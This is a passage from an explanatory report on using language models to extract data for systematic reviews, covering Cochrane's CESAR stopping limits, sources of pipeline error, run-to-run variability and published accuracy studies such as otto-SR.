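The last of these is the most valuable. Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified how AI errors affect a review's findings, and that CESAR is the first study that aims to. That claim needs a small qualification, because Lu and colleagues reran one meta-analysis of intercropping with data from language models. CESAR's 15 health reviews would be much more informative, though they are too few to rule out occasional changes in conclusions. The planned statistics are only exploratory and descriptive.

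According to Cochrane, two author teams began by training on the tools and would then pilot the protocol. Cochrane planned an interim analysis for mid-2026. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner also works, lists the project's dates as 5 March to 30 November 2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) reported that the protocol had appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* and that it expected findings later in the year. It had not published any findings by early December.

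### The stopping limits

The CESAR study has two limits for each measure and stops using a tool that crosses either. Gartlehner presented one set of limits for data extraction in April 2026, and Flemyng presented a slightly different set in June.

| Stop using the tool if | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity is below | 90% | 92% |
| Upper confidence limit for sensitivity is below | 98% | 97% |
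| Estimated share of major errors is above | 3% | 3% |
| Confidence limit for major errors is above | 2.5% | 2% |

The 90% is a minimum. The 98% is a target, and a tool fails only if even an optimistic reading of its results falls short. At first sight this looks lenient, because a tool could score well under 98% and survive. In practice the 98% is nearly always the stricter of the two. With more than a few dozen data elements, a tool that scores 90% has an upper limit below 98% anyway. With 1,000 elements, it would need to score about 97% to survive under the April limits, or 96% under the June ones. (These figures treat the elements as independent. Errors that cluster within articles would widen the interval and lower the score a tool needs.)

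The rule for major errors is harder to follow. Both versions apply the second limit to the upper end of the confidence interval, which for errors is the pessimistic end. Taken literally, the rule requires that upper end to be below 2.5%, which makes the 3% limit redundant, since any estimate above 3% has an upper end above 2.5%. A tool with a true rate of 2% would need about 3,000 checked data elements to pass. Flemyng's explanation, that a tool should be rejected if even the most optimistic estimate misses the target, fits the lower end better. The two readings could lead to opposite decisions about the same tool.

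If even 3% of outcome numbers had major errors, a meta-analysis that used 40 of these numbers would have a 70% chance of containing at least one such error.

### Where the limits came from

The sensitivity limits come from the 2025 survey, which was open to anyone interested and drew 92 responses. Gartlehner explains that the lower limit, 90%, is the 25th percentile of what users expected, and the upper limit, 98%, is the 75th. Three quarters of users therefore wanted more than 90%, and a quarter wanted more than 98%. Flemyng gives a summary figure of 95% for extraction with AI but does not label it as a mean or a median. Gartlehner also cites the 2025 comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction, apparently as the source of the limits on major errors.

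A survey is reasonable evidence of what people will accept but much weaker evidence of what reviews need, because nobody had told the respondents how often an error of a given size changes a conclusion. Flemyng also notes that some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant in the questions, and that some expectations were not feasible. The published results don't include what respondents expected of people who extract data. They do include expectations of both people and AI for searching, and there respondents expected at least as much of AI as of people.

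They may well have overestimated how accurately people extract data. In the 2025 comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, human-only extraction had a sensitivity of 86.5%, which is below CESAR's lower limit, so the rule would have stopped the method that Cochrane reviews now rely on. AI-assisted extraction, at 89.4%, would also have failed, but by less.

The two studies may define sensitivity differently. The 2025 comparison probably counted wrong values as missing. If CESAR counted every value found, right or wrong, the same extraction would score higher there. The cautious method in the earlier example found 62 of 80 reported values and got 60 of them right, so its sensitivity would be 78% if wrong values counted as found and 75% if they counted as missing. Scores also depend on the mix of data elements and on the reference standard. If researchers treated the human data as correct by default,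 people would score 100%.

If the definitions do match, CESAR's limits do not test whether AI is as good as people, although Cochrane calls the second one a "non-inferiority margin". The study would drop a tool with a sensitivity of 89%, which would miss 110 of every 1,000 reported data elements, even though people would miss 135. That is defensible in a study with room for two tools and five more waiting, where a high bar does little harm. As a general rule for reviewers, it would be hard to justify unless the tool's errors were more damaging, because rejecting the tool would leave reviews with more gaps.

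Lowering the bar to 86.5% also seems wrong, because it would make a fairly poor record the permanent standard. It would be better to apply the same limits to both methods and see what it takes for either to meet them. CESAR can help because it measures the usual method in the same set of reviews.

### A different bar for different data

A single accuracy figure for a whole extraction form can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a form has 80 study characteristics and 20 outcome numbers, and a model gets 99% of the characteristics right but only 80% of the outcome numbers. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but one in five of the numbers that go into the meta-analysis is wrong.

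Cochrane already has different rules on double extraction for these data. Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* goes further and describes a decision about a single field, the source of a study's sponsorship. Deciding field by field seems right, because a wrong sponsor could affect a judgement about bias but can't reverse the pooled estimate, as swapped groups can.

The required accuracy should also depend on how easily an error would change the result. Suppose the meta-analysis again has 40 numbers, and the team will accept a 5% risk that an extraction error changes its main conclusion. If each error has a chance h of changing the conclusion by itself, the error rate can be at most about 0.13% divided by h.

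| Share of errors that would change the conclusion | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 98.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 93.6% |

A model with 95% accuracy would be good enough for the last review but far too unreliable for the first. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it overrates a model that repeats the same error.

A team can roughly estimate h by putting deliberate mistakes into its own table. In the exercise review, counting one extra fall in any group would leave the interval below 1, but swapping the groups in any of the three trials would push it above. The team could therefore tolerate an occasional miscount but would need to be nearly certain that every number was in the right group.

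A team can't tell how fragile a result is until it has extracted the data. It could extract everything by a quicker method, run this test and then recheck the numbers that matter most. But an extraction error, such as entering a standard error as a standard deviation, can make a weak result look robust, so the team would have to check for such errors before relying on the test.

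## How does a language model extract data, and where does it go wrong?

A team that extracts data with a language model usually sends each article through a series of steps, called a pipeline. Software converts the PDF into text or images, the model receives some or all of the article along with instructions, and its answers go into a table. Errors can arise at every step, including those that don't involve the model.

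### Getting the article into the model

A PDF stores the position of each character on the page, but often not which column heading a number belongs to. Conversion software must infer the order of the text and the layout of the tables, and it can put a number in the wrong column before the model receives the text. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024) found that GPT-4, which needed an outside plug-in to open PDFs, extracted only 68.8% of the data elements from ten articles correctly. Most of the errors came from the plug-in. When the researchers gave GPT-4 selected text from the same articles, it extracted everything correctly, although they had already done part of the task by selecting the text.

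Current models accept PDFs directly, but reviewers cannot inspect how the provider's software converts them. Tables remain a weak point. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compares ChatGPT with Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. ChatGPT's errors were mostly in running text and Elicit's mostly in tables, but every item that both tools got wrong came from a table.

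The team also has to choose between sending the model the whole article and sending only the passages most likely to contain the answer. In the second approach, called retrieval, software cuts the article into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the chunks closest in meaning to the question. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses chunks of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each overlapping the next by half, and sends the model the three closest matches.

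If the right passage is not among those three, the model cannot answer correctly, and it may answer from a wrong one. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* evaluates a retrieval pipeline that the UK Health Security Agency built for public health reviews. The pipeline sometimes gave the dates when the journal received or accepted the manuscript as the period the study covered. Retrieval can also separate a table from the caption or footnote that explains it.

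Sending the whole article avoids this problem but gives the model more numbers to choose from. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system that does this and reports that its known failures include extracting data from the wrong table and misidentifying primary endpoints (a trial's main outcomes).

### The prompt, the answer and the calculations

The prompt contains general instructions and a definition of each data element, and small changes to it can affect the answers. Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, found that GPT-4 gave better answers when they labelled a field "n_participants" instead of "study_size". A question about participants worked well near the top of the list of questions but often produced no answer further down. They tried about 20 versions of one prompt to get a complete list of outcomes from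 two abstracts.

Some apparent model errors are partly errors in the prompt. In the public health study, the reviewers wanted the dates of each study, but their prompt asked for its duration and gave "10 weeks" as an example. Another prompt asked for any relevant subgroups, and the model sometimes described ones that the study did not have. More specific prompts can help. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026), the models found up to 15% more of the data when the prompt named the outcomes that each meta-analysis needed.

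Most pipelines request the answers in a structured format, such as JSON, in which each value has a label that other software can read. Sometimes the pipeline produces no usable answer. When Lu and colleagues ran their single direct prompt on the 90 intercropping articles, between 4 and 42 articles had no output, depending on the model. The causes included software errors and answers that the software could not read.

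Many pipelines also have the model give a quotation or location for each value, so that a person can find it quickly. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to check that each cited location existed and retrieve the text there, which succeeded for 891 of 931 numbers (96%). As they point out, this doesn't prove that the text supports the answer, since a genuine quotation can come from the wrong row of a table. Some pipelines have the model rate its confidence, but Lin and Yeh warn that nobody has checked whether their model's confidence scores match its accuracy.

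Some values have to be derived, such as a standard deviation calculated from a confidence interval. It is safer to have the model find the inputs and an ordinary program do the arithmetic, as Xie and colleagues do, but the pipeline also has to prevent the model from changing the result. In one of their tests, a model used a calculator eight times while rating the certainty of evidence. The calculator was right each time, but the model replaced four of the answers with wrong ones in its final output.

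Finally, the pipeline exports the table to statistical software, which accepts any number in the right format. Xie and colleagues found that meta-pipe had extracted 58 events instead of 36 from a stroke trial. The wrong number went into the calculations and then the draft manuscript.

Adding more steps does not necessarily help. Lu and colleagues also tried a system in which several AI agents divided up the work, but the single direct prompt generally did better. When they checked eight articles by hand, they found that the multi-agent system had produced eight records for an article that should have had three, 15 for one that should have had two, and none for two others.

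### One table, several plausible answers

Trial B was the largest trial in the invented review of exercise classes. Suppose that, for each of two time points, its article reports two counts of the people who fell. One count comes from an analysis of everyone assigned to each group (intention-to-treat), and the other comes from an analysis of only those who followed the plan (per-protocol).

| | Exercise | Usual care |
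|---|---|---|
| Three months, everyone assigned | 22 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Three months, per-protocol | 15 of 160 | 28 of 190 |
| Six months, everyone assigned | 40 of 200 | 56 of 200 |
| Six months, per-protocol | 26 of 160 | 53 of 190 |

The review needs the third row. But if the model is asked for "events in the treatment group", all four numbers in the exercise column fit. If the article calls usual care "treatment as usual", the four in the usual-care column arguably fit too. All eight numbers are plausible and appear in the article, so the model could support any of them with a genuine quotation.

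| Numbers entered for Trial B | Trial B's risk ratio | Pooled risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, everyone assigned (correct) | 0.71 | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.92) |
| Three months, everyone assigned | 0.73 | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) |
| Six months, per-protocol | 0.58 | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.84) |
| Exercise at three months, usual care at six months | 0.39 | 0.51 (0.37 to 0.70) |
| Correct row, groups swapped | 1.40 | 1.06 (0.80 to 1.40) |

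Using three-month results for both groups hardly changes the pooled estimate, so nobody would notice the mistake from the result. Using three-month results for the exercise group and six-month results for the comparison group is much worse, because people in the exercise group then have only half as much time to fall. This could easily happen if the pipeline prompts the model for each number separately.

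A better definition is "The number of people assigned to exercise classes who fell at least once within six months of assignment. Count everyone assigned, whether or not they attended. If the article does not report this, answer 'not reported' and do not substitute another result." Only the 40 fits this definition. The words "fell at least once" also exclude the total number of falls, which would be higher if some people fell twice. The definition's last sentence matters for articles that report only three-month or per-protocol results, where the model might otherwise return the closest number it finds.

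People also need precise definitions. Gartlehner reports that in the comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction, some definitions were so vague that one team extracted intention-to-treat results and the other extracted per-protocol results. The adjudicators could decide that neither team was wrong.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A system can extract the wrong data even when the request defines the outcome precisely. Xie and colleagues asked several systems for deaths within 90 days in SELECT2, a trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after large strokes. One system, the general-purpose agent OpenHands, returned deaths in hospital instead.

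| | Clot removal | Medical treatment alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days (correct) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 | 0.93 |
| Deaths in hospital (extracted) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 | 0.93 |

The wrong figures happen to give the same risk ratio as the correct ones to two decimal places, so checking the risk ratio would not have caught the error. But the review would have reported that 24% of patients died after clot removal, when the correct figure was 38%, and would have given the trial too little weight in the meta-analysis.

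Similar errors occur with simpler data. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that the model sometimes gave the number of people at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. The wrong information it inserted usually came from elsewhere in the article. The public health pipeline sometimes listed outcomes that the authors had only mentioned in the introduction or suggested for future research.

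It is less clear how often models attach a number to the wrong treatment group or mistake a standard error for a standard deviation (SD), because evaluations often combine these mistakes with other wrong values. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026), for example, has a single category for data from the wrong group, outcome, time point or analysis. Evaluations should count each mistake separately, since either can reverse or greatly exaggerate a result.

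Models can also get an SD right where people got it wrong. In an early test that Gartlehner describes, people had extracted an SD of 1.1 for disease duration, and Claude found that it should have been 11.1. This was a minor error in a description of the patients, but the same error in the SDs of an outcome in both groups would give the trial about 100 times its proper weight.

### Omitted and invented data

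Most of the model errors that Oami and colleagues found were omissions. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, on 36 studies used for a Japanese guideline on sepsis. In the first round with the standard prompt, the models made about 250 errors on outcome data. Of these, 224 were missing values, 17 were incorrect values and five were made-up values.

Newer models still leave data out. Xie and colleagues tested five extraction systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and again with GPT-6.1 Terra. All five missed more results with GPT-6.1 Terra, although four returned a smaller proportion of wrong values. Xie and colleagues' own system extracted 87% of results completely and correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 69% with GPT-6.1 Terra.

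When a model omits a value, it has often failed to make a simple inference. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports 98 errors by Claude on randomised trials, 79 of them about the number of participants. In about 62% of the errors, the article only implied the answer, and in the rest it stated the answer outright. The customised ChatGPT often answered "not specified" when the article gave a p-value instead of the effect measure the reviewers wanted. Telling a model not to guess could make this worse, because some values on an extraction form have to be derived from what the article reports.

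Models also invent data, though less often. In Gartlehner's early test of 160 data elements, Claude made up some of the data for one treatment group. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, GPT-4 called an animal experiment a randomised controlled trial, although the abstract did not mention random allocation. A plausible guess like this is harder to spot than an impossible number.

### Figures, supplements and second reports

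Some data never reach the model. Achterberg and colleagues' pipeline passes only text to the model, so it misses information in figures and tables. Lu and colleagues excluded anything that appeared only in an image. If a trial reports survival only as a graph, a text-only pipeline can't extract it. A model that receives page images can estimate survival from the graph, but the team should record the value as an estimate. People also have trouble with graphs, as Hamilton and colleagues' replication of ten reviews showed.

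Supplements cause a similar problem, because journals often put detailed tables of side effects in a separate file, and meta-pipe cannot reliably extract data from these files. If a pipeline receives only the main article, "not reported" may be correct for that file but wrong for the trial. The error becomes more serious if somebody then enters "not reported" as zero events.

A pipeline may also treat several reports of one trial as separate studies and so count the trial more than once. Xie and colleagues' system groups the reports of each trial before extraction and leaves doubtful cases unresolved. In their test, it recovered 93% of the additional reports, while the standard versions of the four other systems recovered 28% to 83%. Grouped reports can still contain conflicting data, such as different numbers of deaths in the registry and the article, so the team needs a rule for choosing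 between them.

### Why linking a number is harder than finding it

In their February 2026 study of structural failures, Tan and D'Souza tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL keep related pieces of information together. The 52 test papers came from five fields, including medicine and civil engineering, and reported 1,147 statistical associations between variables, such as correlations and odds ratios.

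The tasks ranged from finding one fact to assembling a complete record of every association in a paper. A record counted as correct only if every part was right. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and have a maximum of 1. Each score is averaged over both models and over two ways of supplying the papers, one at a time or all together.

| What the model had to extract | F1 |
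|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of independent and dependent variables | 0.26 |
| Pairs, with the statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs, with the method, conditions and size of the effect | 0.00 |

Part of the decline is arithmetic. If each of five parts is right 80% of the time, independently, the whole record is right only 33% of the time. But the parts also differ in difficulty. An article may state its sample size in one sentence, which a model can find and copy. To record an effect correctly, the model has to combine a number with its row label, column heading and table caption, and perhaps with a description of the method several pages earlier. The same variables may appear in many analyses, so many wrong combinations can look right.

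The errors fit this explanation. In the tasks that involved pairs, 688 of 4,430 wrong records (15.5%) had the independent and dependent variables exactly reversed. This is similar to swapping the treatment and control groups, but not the same mistake. In the two hardest tasks, when papers were supplied one at a time, 518 of 2,403 wrong records (21.6%) attached a real pair of variables to the wrong method, effect or conditions.

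Papers with many results were harder. On the hardest task, average recall fell from 0.45 for papers with up to five associations to 0.32 for those with more than 30. These figures conflict with the F1 score of 0.00 for the same task, because a model with recall well above zero must have extracted some records correctly. Tan and D'Souza may have used a looser definition of a match for the recall figures, but they do not explain the difference.

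Giving the models all the papers on a topic at once also made the results worse. Across all tasks, the average F1 score fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2. This is a good reason to process one study at a time.

The near-total failure on the hardest task probably overstates the problem for an ordinary review. Tan and D'Souza asked for every association in each paper, about 22 on average, whereas a team reviewing treatments usually looks for a few outcomes it has defined in advance. The best systems in Xie and colleagues' study were given such a definition for each result and extracted most results completely. Tan and D'Souza also relied on one person to prepare the reference standard and on a language model to judge borderline answers. But the basic difficulty applies to clinical trials too, because a number in a meta-analysis is useless without the right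 group, outcome and time point.

### Getting a different answer the next time

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, when the software should always pick the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers. One reason is that tiny rounding differences in the calculations can change which of two almost equally probable tokens has the higher probability, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

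The public health study measured this by running its pipeline ten times on each of 116 data fields from 16 studies, using Llama 3-70B with the temperature set to 0.01. The agreement rate for each field was the largest share of the ten answers that were identical, so seven identical answers gave a rate of 0.7.

| Data field | Average agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Study design | 0.94 |
| Setting | 0.86 |
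| Study period | 0.69 |
| Participants | 0.61 |
| Outcomes | 0.55 |
| All fields | 0.71 |

This measure exaggerates the practical problem because it counts a change of wording or format as a different answer. The reviewers judged that in 69% of the results the variation would not change a reader's understanding, but in the rest it would. A high agreement rate also does not show that the answer is right, since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

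A model's numerical answers may vary less between runs than its text answers. Schmidt and colleagues ran GPT-4 twice at a temperature of zero, and its numerical and yes-or-no answers did not change. Its text answers were identical 69% of the time and differed substantially 7% of the time. That study used only abstracts, which contain few numbers for a model to confuse. With full articles, Gartlehner found 93.4% agreement between two runs of Claude four weeks apart. The error rates were similar, 3.7% and 3.1%, but only one error occurred in the same place both times.

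Users cannot always reduce the randomness. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, a study of clinical notes, reports that OpenAI fixed the temperature of three of its reasoning models at 1.0. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different task, combining diagrams of causes and effects. Their results varied even with fixed prompts and the lowest temperature.

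Updates are a separate problem, because a provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, or withdraw the model altogether. A team that tested its prompts in March may be using a different model by June, and its test results may no longer apply. Oami and colleagues ran their extraction three times over several weeks through the public websites, without controlling the model version. The answers for outcome data were consistent only 45% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, but the study cannot separate the effect of updates from that of randomness.

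*A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends running a fixed version of a model on one's own computers and recording every prompt and setting. This prevents unannounced updates but does not remove randomness, since the public health team hosted its own model and still got varying answers. A team can at least save the model's original output and the quotations. As with human extraction, other researchers may not be able to reproduce the table, but they can check the one the team used.

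Changes between model versions matter most when a team updates an old review. If one model extracted data from the first 20 trials and its replacement extracts data from the next 10, the two sets may contain different kinds of errors. An apparent difference between older and newer trials could then come from the change of model. The team could use the new model to extract the old trials' data again, but it would have to investigate every number that changed.

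## How accurate are language models working alone?

In tests of fully automated extraction, models have scored from under 30% to over 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the articles used, the data elements extracted and the rules for what counts as correct. In the newest tests, the better systems scored about 70% to 87% on the outcome numbers that go into a meta-analysis.

### One system, two sets of trials

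In Gartlehner's early test, Claude 2 correctly extracted 96.3% of 160 data elements from ten trials. It made six errors, and with so few data elements, its true accuracy could be from about 92% to 98%. Other early tests gave lower scores. Li and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 got 82% of trial characteristics right, and another in which Claude got 70% to 75% of binary outcomes (outcomes that either happen or do not) right.

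Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) used the same ten trials and a much harder set in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*. In their system, GPT-4o writes its own instructions from a review's protocol, extraction manual and column headings, then fills in the form. Their main test came from a 290-trial review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. They scored ten random samples of up to five trials each, so the result is based on at most 50 trials.

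GPT-4o handled 72.6% of the data elements correctly. For the items that the review needed, it gave the right value 74% of the time, a wrong value about 23% of the time, and no value 3% of the time. It filled in 31% of the fields that should have been left blank.

On the ten trials from the Claude 2 test, which were about psoriasis, the same model scored 84.4%. Kataoka and colleagues then changed the procedure because the first one had overlooked some data. They asked for four items at a time and asked again about anything that GPT-4o had failed to find. The score rose to 96.3%, exactly matching Claude 2. They had also tried this procedure on the insomnia trials:

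| | All items at once | Four at a time, asking again about blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia trials | 72.3% | 54.9% |
| Psoriasis trials | 84.4% | 96.3% |

The second procedure was the best on the psoriasis set and the worst on the insomnia set. Asking repeatedly for a value makes a model more likely to supply one, whether or not the article contains it. Many items in the insomnia review should have stayed blank, but GPT-4o left only 3% of them blank with this procedure. The psoriasis articles reported nearly everything on the form, so there were few chances to make this error.

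In the insomnia test, GPT-4o also lost marks for not finding some values that the original reviewers had obtained directly from the trials' authors rather than from the articles. But Kataoka and colleagues excluded some trials in which GPT-4o had miscounted the treatment groups, which removed some of its worst failures from the score.

They also compared two models on five newer insomnia trials, using the same prompts. GPT-4o scored 61.6% and o3, a later OpenAI model, scored 75.3%. Switching to o3 therefore added about 14 percentage points, while GPT-4o's score differed by 23 points between these five trials and the ten psoriasis trials. A model's score on one review is a poor predictor of its score on another, unless the articles and extraction forms are similar.

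### Omitted values and wrong values

In April 2025, Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses about high blood pressure, diabetes and bone disorders. They made a new reference standard from the articles instead of copying the published tables.

Precision was high, typically above 75% for statistical results and often above 95% for items about study quality. Recall was much lower, ranging from 21% to 76% for statistical results, depending on the model and the prompt. Of about 22,200 errors, 88% were missing values and 10% were wrong values, such as a control group recorded as 32 people instead of 17. GPT-4o-mini, which Li and colleagues included because it was small and cheap, usually found fewer than half of the statistical results.

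In Kataoka and colleagues' test, by contrast, wrong values far outnumbered missing ones. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues' basic prompt asked for the relevant characteristics and outcomes in general terms and told the models not to infer or estimate. Kataoka and colleagues' prompt described every item on the form. A model will often leave out a result if the prompt doesn't show that the review needs it, and will often find something to enter for an item the prompt describes. A low error rate among the extracted values can therefore reflect a cautious prompt as much as a capable model.

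Oami and colleagues, who tested three 2024 models on studies of sepsis, scored background information and outcomes separately:

| | Background, no errors | Outcomes, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from how strictly answers were marked. A background answer counted as error-free if about 80% of the information was right, but an outcome number had to be exactly right. Gemini's score of 27.8% is also a poor measure of what it could extract, because nearly all of its errors were omissions. When the researchers told it to look for problems in its answer and improve it, the score rose to 63.0%.

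### Which data elements are hardest?

Three tests of newer or more varied models show the same decline from simple facts to results.

A team at the University of Pennsylvania built EviStreams, software for AI-assisted data extraction, for dental guidelines. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) ran the software without human correction on 125 studies, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The studies came from reviews of tests for oral cancer, antibiotics for jaw surgery, gum treatment for people with diabetes, and ibuprofen for children's pain after surgery.

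*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 91 articles about AI systems that analyse brain scans. The researchers asked the models to extract 22 items from each article.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models in *SciLitBench*. Their 888 papers were the furthest in subject from clinical trials. They were about automating literature reviews, a topic that spans computer science, medicine and social science.

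| Test | Measure | Easier data elements | Harder data elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues | No errors | Background, 82–92% | Outcomes, 28–81% |
| Li and colleagues | Recall | Study information, 52–84% | Statistical results, 21–76% |
| Kataoka and colleagues, o3 on five trials | Accuracy | Text, 82% | Numbers, 74% |
| Kosuri and colleagues, ibuprofen trials | F1 | Patients, 92–94% | Outcomes, 75–80% |
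| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* | Exact match | Simple categories, 89–93% | Items needing judgement or several sections, 3–16% |
| Zabaleta and Lin, best models | Accuracy or recall | Publication year, 97% | Evaluation results, 30% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because the measures differ. The very low figures at the bottom of the table also depend on exact-match scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference standard. In the brain-scan test, all four models scored 0% on each study's main performance figure because the reference standard recorded it in a different form from the models' answers. The 3% to 16% therefore understates how often the models found the right information, though the abstract's figures don't show by how much.

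Zabaleta and Lin avoided this problem on open-ended items by having a model judge whether two answers meant the same thing and adjusting the scores for that judge's known errors. Recall was still low. Some models reached 92% precision on evaluation results, but only by extracting few of them. Items that required sorting papers into categories fell between the extremes. The best overlap between a model's categories and the researchers' was 70% for a paper's subject area and 37% for its technical approach. The models may have used reasonable categories that differed from the researchers'.

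A well-defined outcome number in a clear table can be easier to extract than a description of who took part. In Kosuri and colleagues' gum disease trials, scores were 81% to 83% on the outcome form and 78% to 82% on the patient form. But the outcome form matters most for the pooled estimate, and even the study's best outcome score, 87% for antibiotics, leaves too many discrepancies to ignore.

Their results also show accuracy varying more between test sets than between models. The three models' overall F1 scores were within about 0.05 of one another on any one set of studies, but ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across sets. The definitions of the data elements usually made a small difference and occasionally a large one. When Kosuri and colleagues removed the hints, rules and examples, the median drop across forms was only 0.014, but Claude's score on the form for oral cancer tests fell from 0.72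 to 0.25. They had refined those hints on papers from the same reviews they later used for testing, so a team starting a new review can expect somewhat lower scores.

### Elicit, and scores close to 100%

Bianchi (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model Elicit and Human*, compares the AI research assistant Elicit with human reviewers on seven items from each of 20 randomised trials, for a total of 140 comparisons. The answers were equal in 29 comparisons, Elicit gave more information in 41, the answers agreed only in part in 64, and Elicit contradicted the reviewers in six.

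Nineteen of the 20 answers about the effect of the treatment were partial matches. Elicit did best on study design, where it gave more information than the reviewers every time. A team could therefore use Elicit to describe the trials but still lack much of the information needed to combine their results.

Elicit itself advertises a higher accuracy of 96% for methods, participants and interventions, but this figure does not cover results. The company also cites a randomised trial covering 5,100 data points, in which 1.0% of Elicit's answers were hallucinations, the same rate as for experienced reviewers. That rate does not include missing values, which are much more common.

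According to Elicit, the German consulting firm VDI/VDE used its tool to expand a review of educational interventions from 50 papers to 550, and found the tool 99.4% accurate compared with manual extraction by experts. That is far better than any independent result for clinical outcomes. But without knowing which items the firm checked, we can't tell whether the tool did unusually well or the items were unusually easy.

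The same doubt applies to the highest score, the 100% accuracy that Ishikane and colleagues reported for a tool based on o3 that extracted data on emerging infectious diseases. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, point out that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as the theme, time and place. None of the fields was a quantitative result, such as an effect estimate or a group size, and an abstract would have been enough to fill in all seven.

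There is less independent evidence from outside medicine, and it is mostly less favourable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) notes that research on language models in reviews has concentrated heavily on clinical topics. In the two non-clinical tests described earlier, on intercropping and on statistical associations from five fields, the models had trouble keeping related numbers together. The articles in those tests often contained dozens of results, so the difficulty may come from the number of results per article rather than the academic field.

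### otto-SR

A team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto makes the boldest claim that a model extracts data better than people. The team developed otto-SR, a workflow for screening articles, extracting data and assessing risk of bias. According to *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the workflow uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert PDFs into text, GPT-4.1 to screen articles and o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, to extract data.

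*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers were 79.7% accurate, so otto-SR made about a third as many errors.

The reference standard began as the data in the original reviews. Adjudicators then reassessed those data blind, which normally means without knowing whose answer they were judging. This is much better than assuming that the published data were correct, but its fairness depends on which data points the adjudicators checked. If they checked only those where otto-SR disagreed with the original review, they would have corrected the review's errors that had counted against otto-SR and missed any errors that both had made.

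The human error rate of 20% is close to what remained after pairs of students in Zhu and colleagues' study had checked each other's work, and higher than the roughly 15% that Tahmasebi and colleagues consider typical. But otto-SR's error rate of 6.9% is less than half of even that typical figure. The result is good evidence that a 2025 system could copy data more accurately than many of the people who do this work. However, an accuracy figure counts a misspelt drug name and a pair of swapped groups equally, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were harmless.

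The risk-of-bias ratings from otto-SR agreed closely with the reference standard for randomised trials (Gwet's AC2 of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). AC2 counts similar ratings as partial agreement and can be high when most studies have the same rating, so 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of the ratings were identical.

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database, starting from 146,276 citations. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new meta-analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

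The three changed conclusions can't be attributed to better extraction, because the new analyses also contained 78% more studies, and that alone can make a result significant. For example, if a review finds a risk ratio of 0.80 (0.62 to 1.03) and then adds 78% more data of the same kind with the same average effect, the standard error shrinks by a quarter and the result becomes 0.80 (0.66 to 0.97), with no change to the numbers already extracted. Adding studies with less favourable results can also make a significant result non-significant. To measure the effect of extraction by itself, the team would have to rerun each meta-analysis on the original 64 studies, once with the published data and once with otto-SR's.

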